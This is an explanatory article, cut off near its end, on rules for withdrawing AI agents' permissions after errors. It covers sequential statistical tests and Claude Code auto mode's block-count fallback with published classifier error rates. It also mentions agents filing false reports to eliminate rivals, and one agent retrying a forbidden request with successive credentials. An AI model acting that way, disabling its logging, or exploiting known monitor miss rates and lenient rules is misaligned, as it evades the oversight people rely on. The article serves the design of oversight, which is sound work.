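# Demotion, revocation and probation rules for AI agents after errors

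## Permissions, errors and the reasons for withdrawing authority

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. A chatbot only answers questions, but an agent can also run a command, edit a file, query a database or send a message, then read the result and choose its next step. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an international standard that defines an agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. Ordinary software, usually called the harness, sits between the model and its tools and allows each action, blocks it, or holds it until a human approves.

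A permission lets an agent take a kind of action without asking a human each time. Companies grant permissions because an agent that asks about everything saves little work. But agents sometimes delete the wrong files, ship broken code or access systems they were not meant to touch. Demotion rules determine which permissions an agent loses after such an error, for how long, and what it takes to get them back.

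An agent's permission to act is separate from its ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by the accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it, however capable the model may be. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that an agent may have both the skill and the login for an action even though current evidence no longer justifies letting it act.

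### One agent, three permissions

A coding agent at a software company might hold three permissions. It may edit code in a private working copy, merge its changes into the shared version that every engineer builds on, and deploy that version to the live service that customers use. An engineer can discard a bad edit in seconds and undo a bad merge fairly quickly, but a bad deployment can destroy customer records before anyone looks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for tighter control over actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

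Agents usually gain authority through a good record. At the lowest level in *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, the agent only proposes code and a human applies every change. At the highest, it merges and deploys by itself within a set policy. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) bases promotion on a correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a human had to correct. The windows do not overlap, so one good stretch cannot count twice, and promotion also needs explicit authorisation. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, an agent must complete at least three, five and then eight work cycles before successive promotions, with no critical error in the period. Demotion is much quicker, since one critical error is enough and any team member can trigger it without formal approval. The framework deliberately makes demotion easier than promotion to counteract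 handing over too much too early.

Demotion withdraws some of an agent's permissions or makes some actions subject to human approval again. If the coding agent merges a change that locks customers out of their accounts, the company might withdraw its permission to merge and deploy but still let it edit code. Revocation withdraws all three permissions and sets no date for their return. Probation is a period of reduced permissions or closer checking, with stated conditions for restoring the agent's earlier permissions. For example, a reviewer might have to approve each of the next thirty merges, and the agent would merge alone again if no more than one needed correction.

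### What withdrawal is for

Companies withdraw permissions for three different reasons, and a rule that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most urgent reason to withdraw an agent's authority is to contain further harm. An agent that has merged one bad change may merge another within minutes, and removing the permission stops that even before anyone understands the error. The withdrawal also has to reach work already under way. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's authority is reduced. The order still goes out unless the last checkpoint compares it with the agent's current authority. A coding agent's deployments can also wait in a queue, so a change may go live minutes after a company demotes the agent.

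A second reason to withdraw authority is that an error is evidence about the agent's reliability. Tomašev and colleagues base their treatment of permissions on this idea. They describe access rights as "not static endowments but dynamic states", which last only while the agent maintains the required measures of trust. If its reputation score drops suddenly, or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, software immediately cancels its access and any access derived from it further down a chain of agents. Shajari extends the principle to cases without an error. A trading agent that passed its tests in a calm market may lose the right to trade alone when the market becomes volatile, because the tests no longer reflect the conditions it works in. Both papers are design proposals, and Shajari's own tests cover a single field and use a simulated broker.

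Withdrawing a permission can be justified as containment even if the error turns out to provide little information about the agent. Suppose the bad merge got through because a test server was down and reported success. Stopping the agent was still right. But the error is weak evidence about the agent, so once an engineer has repaired the server, the company has no good reason to keep withholding the permission.

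The third reason, familiar from working life, is incentive. An employee who loses the keys to the server room remembers it and takes more care. It is doubtful that this carries over to a language model. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training fixed, together with the text in front of it. Demotion leaves the weights as they were and, unless somebody arranges otherwise, adds nothing to the text. The next session starts where the last one started, minus a permission. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, therefore has software enforce every sanction, since an agent that receives one in one round may have no awareness of it in the next. (Johnson's simulation never triggered the sanctions, so nobody knows how well they work.)

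The company could tell the agent in its instructions that it lost merge access last week and will lose more permissions if it makes another error. The evidence that such statements work is poor. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared incentives built into a task's structure with incentives stated in the prompt, and the stated ones shifted behaviour in none of the four tasks in which they were tested. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), text about harmful consequences did change what models wrote, but it made their work worse. Their work won 40.5% of quality comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. The text also described harm to the world, which is very different from a threat to the model's own permissions.

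Arbel and colleagues argue that agents do respond to incentives. An agent pursuing a goal adjusts to obstacles, and a sanction is another obstacle if it sets back that goal and the agent learns of it while working. This requires no claim about consciousness. The argument seems fair for an agent with a lasting memory and a project that runs for months, and weaker for a coding agent whose task ends within the hour. An agent may also adjust without behaving better. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated competing agents that could report one another for breaking rules. Under the first rule they tested, any report removed its target at once. Some of the models had extra training on bad advice or insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting. In two of the three environments, those models filed a much larger share of false reports than their well-trained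 counterparts, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a competitor.

There is a stronger case for penalties as an incentive if the developer retrains the model on the record of errors and penalties, because retraining changes its weights. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude. When the learning rule included a penalty, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Those programs learned from each penalty as it was applied, but a deployed language model ordinarily does not, so retraining on the record of its demotion would affect only its successor.

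Demoting an agent can also influence the people responsible for it. A vendor whose agent loses its permissions at a large customer stands to lose money, and the team that wrote the agent's instructions has a reason to rewrite them. Johnson lists signalling to operators among the purposes of sanctions, and Tomašev and colleagues treat reputation as an asset whose loss cuts future earnings. For these incentives to work, the agent's record has to stay attached to a person or organisation. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could alter "Model A" by 1%, call it "Model A.1" and start with a clean record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) raises a similar concern about markets for agents, where an agent might escape a bad reputation if it can easily get a new identity.

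### What exactly to demote

"The agent" that made the bad merge could be any of four things, and the right choice depends on where the error came from.

| Unit | In the running example | Fits an error that comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Session | This afternoon's run on the login code | Something misleading that the agent read during the run |
| Skill | Changes to login code, in every run | Weak ability at one kind of task |
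| Deployment | The model with this company's instructions, tools and memory | A bad instruction, or a tool with too much reach |
| Model version | Every copy with the same weights, at any company | A tendency that training put there |

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, set an agent's authority separately for each skill: "Trust attaches to skills, not to agents." Their sales agent may assess new leads with full autonomy but only draft contract terms for a human to use. A program may lower a skill's autonomy level after a severe failure, but only a human may raise it. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running large computer networks, similarly demotes an agent for one category of incident when its failure rate there passes a limit. Limiting the demotion to one area lets the agent continue useful work in others, but it fits badly when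 the error has little to do with the skill, because an agent that ignored an explicit instruction while changing login code might also ignore instructions in other work.

Copies make the choice harder than it is with employees. The company may run forty copies of its agent at once, all with the same weights. An engineer's blunder is evidence about that engineer, but when one copy blunders, the other thirty-nine would probably have done much the same in its place. The error is therefore evidence about all of them, and handing the task to a fresh copy changes very little. Johnson makes the related point that agents sharing a model give correlated assessments. A second copy will tend to miss the same things as the first, which makes it a poor reviewer.

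Whether one copy's error is evidence against other copies depends on its cause. An error caused by a line in one company's instructions doesn't implicate copies at other companies, but an error caused by the model's weights implicates every copy. Incentives have to reach all the agents that share a goal, and these may not be the same agents that share the fault. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna takes the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna deters nobody. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both to deter them.

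A new model version raises the opposite problem. The weights change even if the tools, code base and instructions stay the same, so the old record is partly stale. Shajari does not presume that earlier authority survives such a change. *Soei* automatically demotes an agent when replayed tests or live results worsen past a threshold, and its example is a model upgrade. Bad records also go stale, because the new version may no longer have the old fault, but wiping them would reward the relabelling that Idowu and colleagues describe. A reasonable middle course is probation, in which the new version edits freely, merges under review, and repeats some of the tasks its predecessor got wrong.

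### Two ways to be wrong

A false demotion withdraws permissions from an agent that was reliable enough to keep them. This affects the owner immediately, as engineers go back to reviewing every merge and releases slow down. The vendor may also lose business. A missed demotion leaves permissions with an agent that should have lost them. Much of the harm can fall on people who had no say in the decision, such as customers whose records disappear, and the owner pays for repairs and refunds later.

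Better evidence can reduce the number of good agents removed without leaving more bad ones in place. Ye and Steinhardt measured how often each rule removed good and bad agents. In two of their three environments, removing agents after a single report removed good ones nearly as fast as bad ones. Their best rule, which weighed each agent's history, removed half as many good agents while being equally successful against bad ones.

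For any given quality of evidence, the decision turns on how the two costs compare. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is unreliable, *F* the cost of a false demotion and *M* the cost of a missed one. Withdrawing the permission costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average and leaving it costs *p* × *M*, so withdrawal is the cheaper course when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a company withdraws a permission when the probability that its agent is unreliable exceeds a threshold. For editing, a missed demotion and a false one do equal harm, so the threshold is 50%. A missed demotion does four times as much harm as a false one for merging, and nineteen times as much for deploying, so those thresholds are 20% and 5%. Suppose also that a reliable agent botches 2% of its merges and an unreliable one 20%, and that the company initially puts the probability that its agent is unreliable at 4%. One botched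 merge raises that probability to about 29%, because an unreliable agent is ten times as likely to botch a merge. The agent keeps editing but loses merging and deploying. On probation, it regains merging after three clean merges in a row, which bring the probability below 20%, and deploying after eleven, which bring it below 5%.

In this invented example, the result depends heavily on the error rate assumed for an unreliable agent. If that rate is 5% of merges instead of 20%, one error raises the probability that the agent is unreliable to only about 9%. The agent then keeps its permission to merge but loses its permission to deploy until it completes twenty-two clean merges. The calculation also assumes that the agent works the same way whether or not a reviewer is checking. That is a fair assumption after an honest mistake, an error that comes from misunderstanding or limited skill. It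 is much less safe after a warning sign, an error that suggests a lasting disposition to exceed or evade limits, because clean work under review may then be weak evidence of what the agent will do alone.

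## Four withdrawal rules worked on one record of errors

A company that runs an agent for months builds up a record of many actions and a few errors, and it needs a rule for turning that record into a decision. One-strike, proportional, decaying and severity-weighted rules can lead to quite different decisions on the same record.

In an invented record, the coding agent takes 1,000 actions without approval and makes four errors. At action 100 it breaks the layout of a web page. At action 600 it breaks an internal report, and at action 650 it slows down the search function. At action 800 it merges a change that locks customers out of their accounts. The company counts each of the first three errors as one unit of harm and the lockout as four.

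### The formulas

Let *x*ₜ be 1 if action *t* is an error and 0 if it is clean, and let *N* be the number of errors so far.

Under the **one-strike** rule, the agent loses the permission as soon as *N* ≥ 1, which happens at action 100. The three later errors never reach customers, but a human has to approve the 897 clean actions that follow.

Under the **proportional** rule, the agent keeps a share 1 − *N*/*K* of its authority, and nothing once *N* reaches *K*. With *K* = 5, an agent that may merge fifty changes a day on its own drops to forty after one error and thirty after two. Besides a daily limit, Shajari lists a narrower range of actions and extra approval requirements as ways to reduce authority gradually, but the paper did not test any such response to an agent's behaviour.

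A plain count never falls, so any agent that works long enough will reach five. A rate over a window, such as the correction rate in *The Digital Apprentice*, avoids this problem because everything older than the window drops out.

A **decaying** rule replaces *N* with a score *D*ₜ = λ*D*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ, where λ is slightly below 1. If λ is 0.9972, an error loses half its weight every 250 actions, and the score falls from 2.4 just after the lockout to 1.4 by action 1,000. Trust scores that recover with error-free work are of this type.

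The **severity-weighted** rule replaces the count with *H* = Σ *w*ₜ*x*ₜ, where *w*ₜ is the harm the company assigns to the error. The total reaches 3 at action 650 and jumps to 7 at action 800.

A single formula covers all of these rules. Let *T*ₜ = λ*T*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ*x*ₜ, and let the agent keep a share 1 − *T*ₜ/*K* of its authority. Setting λ and every *w* to 1 gives the proportional rule, and also setting *K* to 1 gives the one-strike rule. A company can also combine decay and severity, as in the last row of the table below. The table shows the share of authority the agent keeps, with *K* = 5 in every row except the first.

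| Rule | After action 100 | After 600 | After 650 | After 800 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-strike | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Decaying | 80% | 75% | 58% | 52% | 73% |
| Severity-weighted | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Decaying and severity-weighted | 80% | 75% | 58% | 0% | 38% |

The 38% in the last cell depends on the company's decision to count actions done under review. The agent has no authority left after action 800, so it can only do those 200 clean actions under review. If the company lets the score decay with calendar time instead, the agent regains authority while idle, even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

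### Sound and unsound agents

The right outcome depends on what kind of agent produced the record. Suppose a sound agent errs on 0.1% of its actions and an unsound one on 1%. Over 1,000 actions, the sound agent averages one error and the unsound one averages ten.

The sound agent has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 actions without an error, so a one-strike rule has a 63% chance of demoting it. The same rule almost certainly demotes the unsound agent, on average at its hundredth action.

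If the company waits for five errors, the point at which the proportional rule above leaves nothing, the probability of demoting the sound agent falls to about 0.4%, and the rule still demotes the unsound agent about 97% of the time. But the unsound agent's fifth error comes at action 500 on average, and by then customers have experienced five errors instead of the one allowed under the one-strike rule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the same trade-off for any threshold at which a monitor intervenes.

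### The benchmark

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to strike this balance with as few observations as possible. His sequential probability ratio test was meant for quality control in factories. After each item, the test compares how probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad with how probable they would be if it were good. It stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way.

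For the coding agent, an error is ten times as probable if the agent is unsound (1% against 0.1%). A clean action is very slightly less probable (99% against 99.9%). Multiplying these ratios over the whole record gives the weight of evidence, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

- each error adds ln(0.01/0.001) = ln 10 = 2.30
- each clean action adds ln(0.99/0.999), which is about −0.009

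So it takes some 254 clean actions to cancel one error.

The error rates that the company will accept determine the boundaries. Let α be the probability of demoting a sound agent and β the probability of clearing an unsound one. Suppose the company demotes an agent once its record is at least *A* times as probable for an unsound agent as for a sound one. Every record that leads to demotion meets that condition, so an unsound agent is at least *A* times as likely to be demoted, which means 1 − β ≥ *A*α. Setting *A* = (1 − β)/α keeps false demotions within the limit, and the same argument in reverse gives the boundary for clearing an agent. With both limits at 1%, *A* is 99, so the company demotes at ln 99 = 4.595 and clears at −4.595.

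Two errors add up to 4.605, just enough to cross the upper boundary if at most one clean action came before the second error. Three errors add up to 6.91, enough to cross even with 255 clean actions. An agent that starts from neutral is therefore demoted if it makes three errors within about 255 actions. An agent with no errors crosses the lower boundary after 508 actions.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the theorem and explains that the boundaries are only approximate because the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. The jumps here are large, at 2.30 each. When they are taken into account, the real probability of demoting a sound agent is about 0.5%, and an unsound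 agent lasts about 380 actions and makes nearly four errors. The five-error rule has a similar rate of false demotion, but it lets an unsound agent make five errors and fails to demote 3% of unsound agents within 1,000 actions.

Researchers already apply the test to AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it on pass-or-fail runs to decide whether an agent's success rate has dropped. *E-valuator* (2025) runs a sequential test on a single task while the agent is still working on it, and lets the user choose whether to limit false alarms or missed failures. The main alternative is to watch a dashboard until the number looks good enough. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that stopping this way invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, which holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Ending an agent's probation after the first good week has the same problem.

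### Credit for old work

On the invented record, Wald's test never demotes the agent. The total falls to −3.1 over the 499 clean actions after the first error, and three errors in quick succession raise it only to 2.0. By action 1,000 it is 0.2, which is almost no evidence either way. It ends near zero because the agent's four errors in 1,000 actions are close to the break-even rate of about 3.9, at which errors and clean actions balance.

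Yet three of the agent's errors fell within 201 actions, which would have been enough to trigger withdrawal if it had started from neutral. It avoided this because its earlier clean work counted in its favor. This is fair if the agent stayed the same throughout, but a model upgrade at action 590 would have made much of that work outdated as evidence of how it performs.

The usual remedy, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is to stop the total from falling below zero. Clean work can then cancel past errors but can't offset future ones. On the same record, the total reaches 2.3 at action 600, 4.2 at action 650 and 5.1 at action 800, so the company demotes the agent at the lockout. However, the 1% limit on false demotion no longer holds indefinitely, because any sound agent will eventually make three errors close together, although a rough calculation puts such clusters tens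 of thousands of actions apart.

If a company never restarts the test after clearing an agent, the agent can keep its permission even after it starts failing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* checked a related reliability certificate, which an agent keeps once it has earned it, and found that the certificate remained valid through 340 consecutive failures. The certificate records past performance, but a permission also has to depend on current performance.

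Two of the test's assumptions may not hold. The first is that errors are independent, given the kind of agent. Suppose a sound agent's errors come in batches of five because a broken test server passes everything. The agent's average error rate may still be 0.1%, but the first batch adds 11.5 to the total, which is enough to demote the agent at once. Engineers can guard against this by counting errors with the same cause as one error.

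The test also compares only two error rates. An agent that errs on 0.3% of its actions errs three times as often as a sound one, but its rate is below the break-even rate, so its total drifts towards clearance. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that a monitor built for one fixed bad rate can let such an agent accumulate excess errors for as long as it runs, and that one that tests a mixture of rates avoids this.

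### How fast errors should fade

Wald's test is itself a decaying rule, and it gives the decay a rate that the company doesn't have to guess. For rare errors, the number of clean actions that cancel one error is roughly

ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the error rates of a sound and an unsound agent. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes ten times as many clean actions to make up for an error. With the merge error rates of 2% and 20%, about eleven clean merges cancelled one botched merge. The ratio between the rates is ten there too, but clean merges were much harder for the unreliable agent to produce, so each one counted for more.

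A company that copies its decay rate from elsewhere can end up with one that is much too fast or too slow. With a half-life of twenty actions, an error by the unsound agent loses 97% of its weight before the next one, which comes a hundred actions later on average, so the score hardly ever builds up. With no decay, the five-error rule demotes even a sound agent after about 5,000 actions.

### When one error is enough

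A one-strike rule does badly with ordinary errors because they are weak evidence, but some errors are much stronger evidence. Suppose a sound agent switches off its own logging once in a million actions and an unsound one once in ten thousand. A single instance adds ln 100 = 4.605, which is enough on its own to cross the boundary. The weakness is that nobody has watched enough sound agents to know how often they do this, so in practice somebody has to judge that the act is at least a hundred times as likely from an unsound agent as from a sound one.

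One error can also justify withdrawing a permission if a second would be intolerable, even if the first reveals little about the agent's reliability. That is why the coding agent lost its permission to deploy after a single botched merge but kept its permission to edit.

In an extreme case, a missed demotion is a thousand times as bad as a false one, so the company should not grant the permission until the odds that the agent is unsound are below one in a thousand. If the company initially puts the chance that the agent is unsound at 4%, reaching those odds takes 413 clean actions under review. An agent that has only just qualified loses the permission at its first error and needs about 254 more clean actions to regain it. This one-strike rule with probation follows from the same arithmetic as the rules that tolerate more errors.

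No withdrawal rule prevents the first error. If even one error in an action would be intolerable, the agent should need human approval each time it takes that action.

### Severity and luck

Weighting errors by severity is intuitive, since a lockout matters more than a crooked page layout, but harm depends partly on luck. An agent that runs a deletion command in the wrong folder makes the same mistake whether it deletes an empty test directory or the only copy of the customer records.

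Suppose that one error in twenty hits live data, and that the company weighs errors by actual harm, demoting an agent only when it hits live data. Over 1,000 actions, the unsound agent makes ten errors on average but has only a 39% chance of hitting live data, so the company keeps 61% of its unsound agents. It also demotes 5% of the sound ones, for the same kind of error that it ignores in other agents when live data isn't hit. If luck alone decides where an error lands, a harmful error is ten times as likely from an unsound agent as from a sound one, the same ratio as for a harmless error, so the harm is no additional evidence that the agent is unsound.

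This is a strong argument for weighing errors by potential harm. A company could score every misdirected deletion by the average harm such deletions cause, so that a one-in-twenty chance of twenty units of harm counts as one unit each time. But someone has to estimate those chances, whereas actual harm can at least be measured. The estimate depends on how many bad outcomes they imagine, and almost any error with a deletion command could have been a catastrophe under slightly different circumstances.

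*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems as they run, ties its response more closely to actual harm. By default, a completed harm in a high-consequence area stops the system until a review, while repeated near misses lead only to repairs. Closing the case on either a failure or a near miss requires at least one change to the evaluation. The distinction makes sense if a near miss means that a safeguard worked. A deletion that a backup made harmless is evidence that the backup works, while one that destroyed the records shows that no safeguard protected them. *R-BED* also stops the system when a safeguard that was the only barrier fails its retest. But if a deletion was harmless only because the folder happened to be empty, no safeguard stopped it, and a company has no reason to treat it more leniently than one that did damage.

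Wald's test suggests weighting each error by how much it reveals about the agent and setting the boundary by how much harm the next error could do, whereas a severity-weighted score merges the two. A lockout caused by a typing slip may deserve little weight, while quietly switching off logging may deserve a lot, even though nobody was harmed. The company could use the same weights with a strict boundary for deploying and a loose one for editing.

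### Forgiveness under noise

Game theorists have studied the similar problem of how to respond to bad behaviour that may have been an accident. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, a player could either keep some money or give it up so that a partner gained a larger amount. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main sessions, a computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8, and the partner saw only the result, so the partner could not be sure whether a refusal to cooperate was deliberate.

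Players were patient after a partner's first defection, and kept cooperating between 63% and 67% of the time when the benefit was at least twice the cost. Their patience varied considerably with how often moves went wrong. With the benefit at four times the cost, they let a first defection pass in 42% of cases when no moves went wrong, 77% when one in sixteen did and 66% when one in eight did. They were slower to resume cooperation once they had begun to punish, and did so in about a third of cases when the benefit was highest and one move in eight went wrong.

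Patience also helped when the benefit of cooperating was high. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies the players were using and simulated how well each would do against that mixture. Grim, the game's version of a one-strike rule, cooperates until either player defects, then never cooperates again. At the highest benefit, it earned 24.0 points per game. A strategy that began punishing only after two defections in a row, and stopped when the defections did, earned 29.7. Punishing every defection but forgiving at once earned 29.0, and waiting for three consecutive rounds with a defection before permanently ending cooperation earned 29.2. Either delay or forgiveness therefore recovered most of what Grim lost. When the benefit was only one and a half times the cost, players who never cooperated did best. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications,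 lists one repeat of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

Permanently demoting an agent over a single noisy signal wastes a valuable relationship, though the case for patience is weaker when the agent's work is worth little more than the risk it brings. The game's speed of forgiveness does not carry over to the coding agent. In the game, a partner who meant to cooperate appeared to defect one time in eight, and a partner who meant to defect did so seven times in eight, so one cooperative move exactly cancelled one defection. The coding agent needs 254 error-free results to cancel one error.

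Punishment in the game also works as an incentive. Players choose whether to defect, knowing that a partner may retaliate, and they lose money when it happens. Leniency is risky there because a clever player can exploit it. In the simulation, a strategy that defected first and then turned patient would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used. An agent that makes an honest mistake didn't choose to make it, so a harsher rule would not make the agent more careful, and the only risk of leniency is the harm from further errors. But an agent that can work out how many errors the rule allows could exploit leniency too.

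### Penalty points

The best measurements of a rule that weighs severity come from penalty points on driving licences, which in some countries lapse after a clean period. *Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012) pooled 70 estimates from 26 studies and found that such systems cut accidents, deaths and injuries by 15 to 20%, but that the effect wore off in under eighteen months. When Denmark launched its system, The Irish Times reported in *Denmark gets the point* that three points in three years would mean a new driving test and then three years' probation. *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?* (Abay, 2018) found that Danish drivers with points committed 9 to 34% fewer offences. *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that this reduction faded after two years, while conditional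 suspension of the licence had a lasting effect. Drivers improved only on the type of offence they had been penalised for.

These results depend on drivers who know their tally and want to keep their licence. In Norway, the transport research institute TØI found that drivers close to losing their licence committed fewer further offences. A deployed model usually isn't given a tally of its errors, so the deterrent effect may not carry over. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño also note that points take repeat offenders off the road. This effect doesn't require the offender to learn, so it should work as well for agents.

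## Counting blocked actions: the fallback rule in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in rule for withdrawing a permission called auto mode. In auto mode, the agent works without asking a human before each step, and a second language model, the classifier, checks the riskier steps. If the classifier blocks too many of them, the decisions go back to the human. Anthropic has published the thresholds, the classifier's error rates and a test of how well people do the same job, so outsiders can work out how the rule behaves.

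### How the rule works

Every action the agent proposes goes through checks in a fixed order, which Anthropic describes in the product's documentation. The user's rules come first and settle most of the cases they cover. Software then approves actions that only read files, along with most edits inside the project folder. Almost everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

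Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier, which works in two stages. First, a fast filter, told to block when in doubt, gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning through it before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

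The session continues after a block. The agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block, so a false block usually leads to one retry. Claude Code counts both consecutive blocks and total blocks in the session. After three in a row or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the agent has to ask the human again. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total, which returns to zero only when it reaches twenty and triggers a fallback. Users cannot change either threshold. Auto mode resumes as soon as the human approves the action the agent asks about.

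Both thresholds are the same as in the original design, but their effect on unattended runs has changed. These runs, which a company starts from a script with nobody there to answer a prompt, originally ended when they reached either threshold. Now the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. In November 2026, Anthropic gave users at a terminal a similar option, a setting that refuses any call that would otherwise wait for a human's answer and lets the agent continue.

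The total of twenty does not decay, at least until it triggers a fallback. The count of three blocks in a row resets to zero after one allowed action, which is an extreme form of decay. Neither count is weighted by severity, so a blocked deletion and a blocked leak of customer data each add one. Severity does affect whether a user can override a block. A user can clear many blocks by approving the specific action, but auto mode allows no exceptions to the default rule against sending sensitive data outside the company. *Auto Mode*, a documentation page for the rival agent Qwen Code, gives the same limit of three blocks in a row, after which only the next call goes to the human.

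### What the error rates imply

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked about forty (0.4%). The company also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. Both rates are for an earlier classifier that ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

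At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong has an average of twenty calls falsely blocked out of every 5,000 checked. If false blocks were independent, the chance that a given three calls in a row would all be falsely blocked would be 0.004³, or about one in sixteen million. The chance of such a run anywhere in the 5,000 calls would be about one in 3,000.

These thresholds would work badly with a cruder classifier. The fast filter alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of calls, so it would reach twenty false blocks after about 235 calls. The second stage removes most of these errors but raises the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%.

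Even with the better rate, most demotions under a one-strike rule would be false. If one checked call in a thousand were dangerous, then out of 10,000 calls the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and forty of the 9,990 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be false alarms.

Unlimited retries would be risky too, because each new attempt at a dangerous action is another chance for the classifier to miss it. Banks block a card after a few wrong PINs for much the same reason. If misses were independent, the classifier would have a 43% chance of missing at least one of three attempts.

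### Why blocks come in runs

In practice, blocks are often correlated. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the code repositories already linked to it. If a company keeps its build files in a cloud folder that isn't listed as trusted, the classifier may block the first three uploads for the same reason. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, and the remedy is to list the destination as trusted. Like the errors caused by a broken test server, these blocks share one cause and are weak evidence about the agent.

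Justified blocks also cluster, because an agent that fails to reach its goal tends to try again. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, a fixed gate refused eleven requests. All eleven came from the same agent, in five of the 90 steps that the agents worked through behind the gate. Seven came from a single attempt, in which the agent sent a forbidden request with one credential after another and then openly reported this in its final message. The numbers are small and the gate was much simpler than Anthropic's classifier, but Claude Code's rule would have brought in a human after the third refusal if no allowed call came in between.

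Three blocks in a row may therefore mean that the classifier lacks a fact about the company's systems, or that the agent keeps trying to do something it should not. The count alone doesn't show which, but a human can supply the missing fact or stop the agent. A mistaken fallback only causes an interruption, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify one.

The limit of twenty covers sessions in which routine work separates the blocks, so that they never form a run of three. In a session of 1,000 checked calls, chance alone would produce four false blocks on average, and the probability of twenty would be about one in a hundred million. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block. If a session of ordinary length reaches twenty, the blocks almost certainly have a persistent cause, but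 a very long session can reach twenty by chance because the count never falls.

### Independent tests of the classifier

Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on harder work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the target, scope or risk open. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones, partly because more than a third of all actions were project edits, which never go to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

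At that rate, an agent would reach twenty false blocks after about 63 checked calls, compared with 5,000 on Anthropic's figures. The chance that three safe calls in a row would all be blocked rises from one in sixteen million to about one in thirty. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a fundamentally different workload and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Frequent fallbacks may even be right on such tasks, because only the user knows what an ambiguous request meant.

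*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several approval systems on 682 tasks in which an agent could do harm while carrying out a development request. Auto mode modestly reduced harm, from 19.7% of tasks with no approval to 14.8%. On a separate set of harmless tasks, it wrongly blocked 3.9%. Neither the agent nor the classifier ran on an Anthropic model, so the results are evidence more about the design than about the product Anthropic ships. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with an approver that could see what each command had done in a disposable copy of the workspace, harm fell to 10.0%.

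Better detection would improve the fallback rule as well, since a dangerous action that the classifier allows adds nothing to either count.

### Falling back to a human

The fallback is safer only if the human judges better than the classifier at that moment, and Anthropic's evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic used a research vendor to recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

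Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

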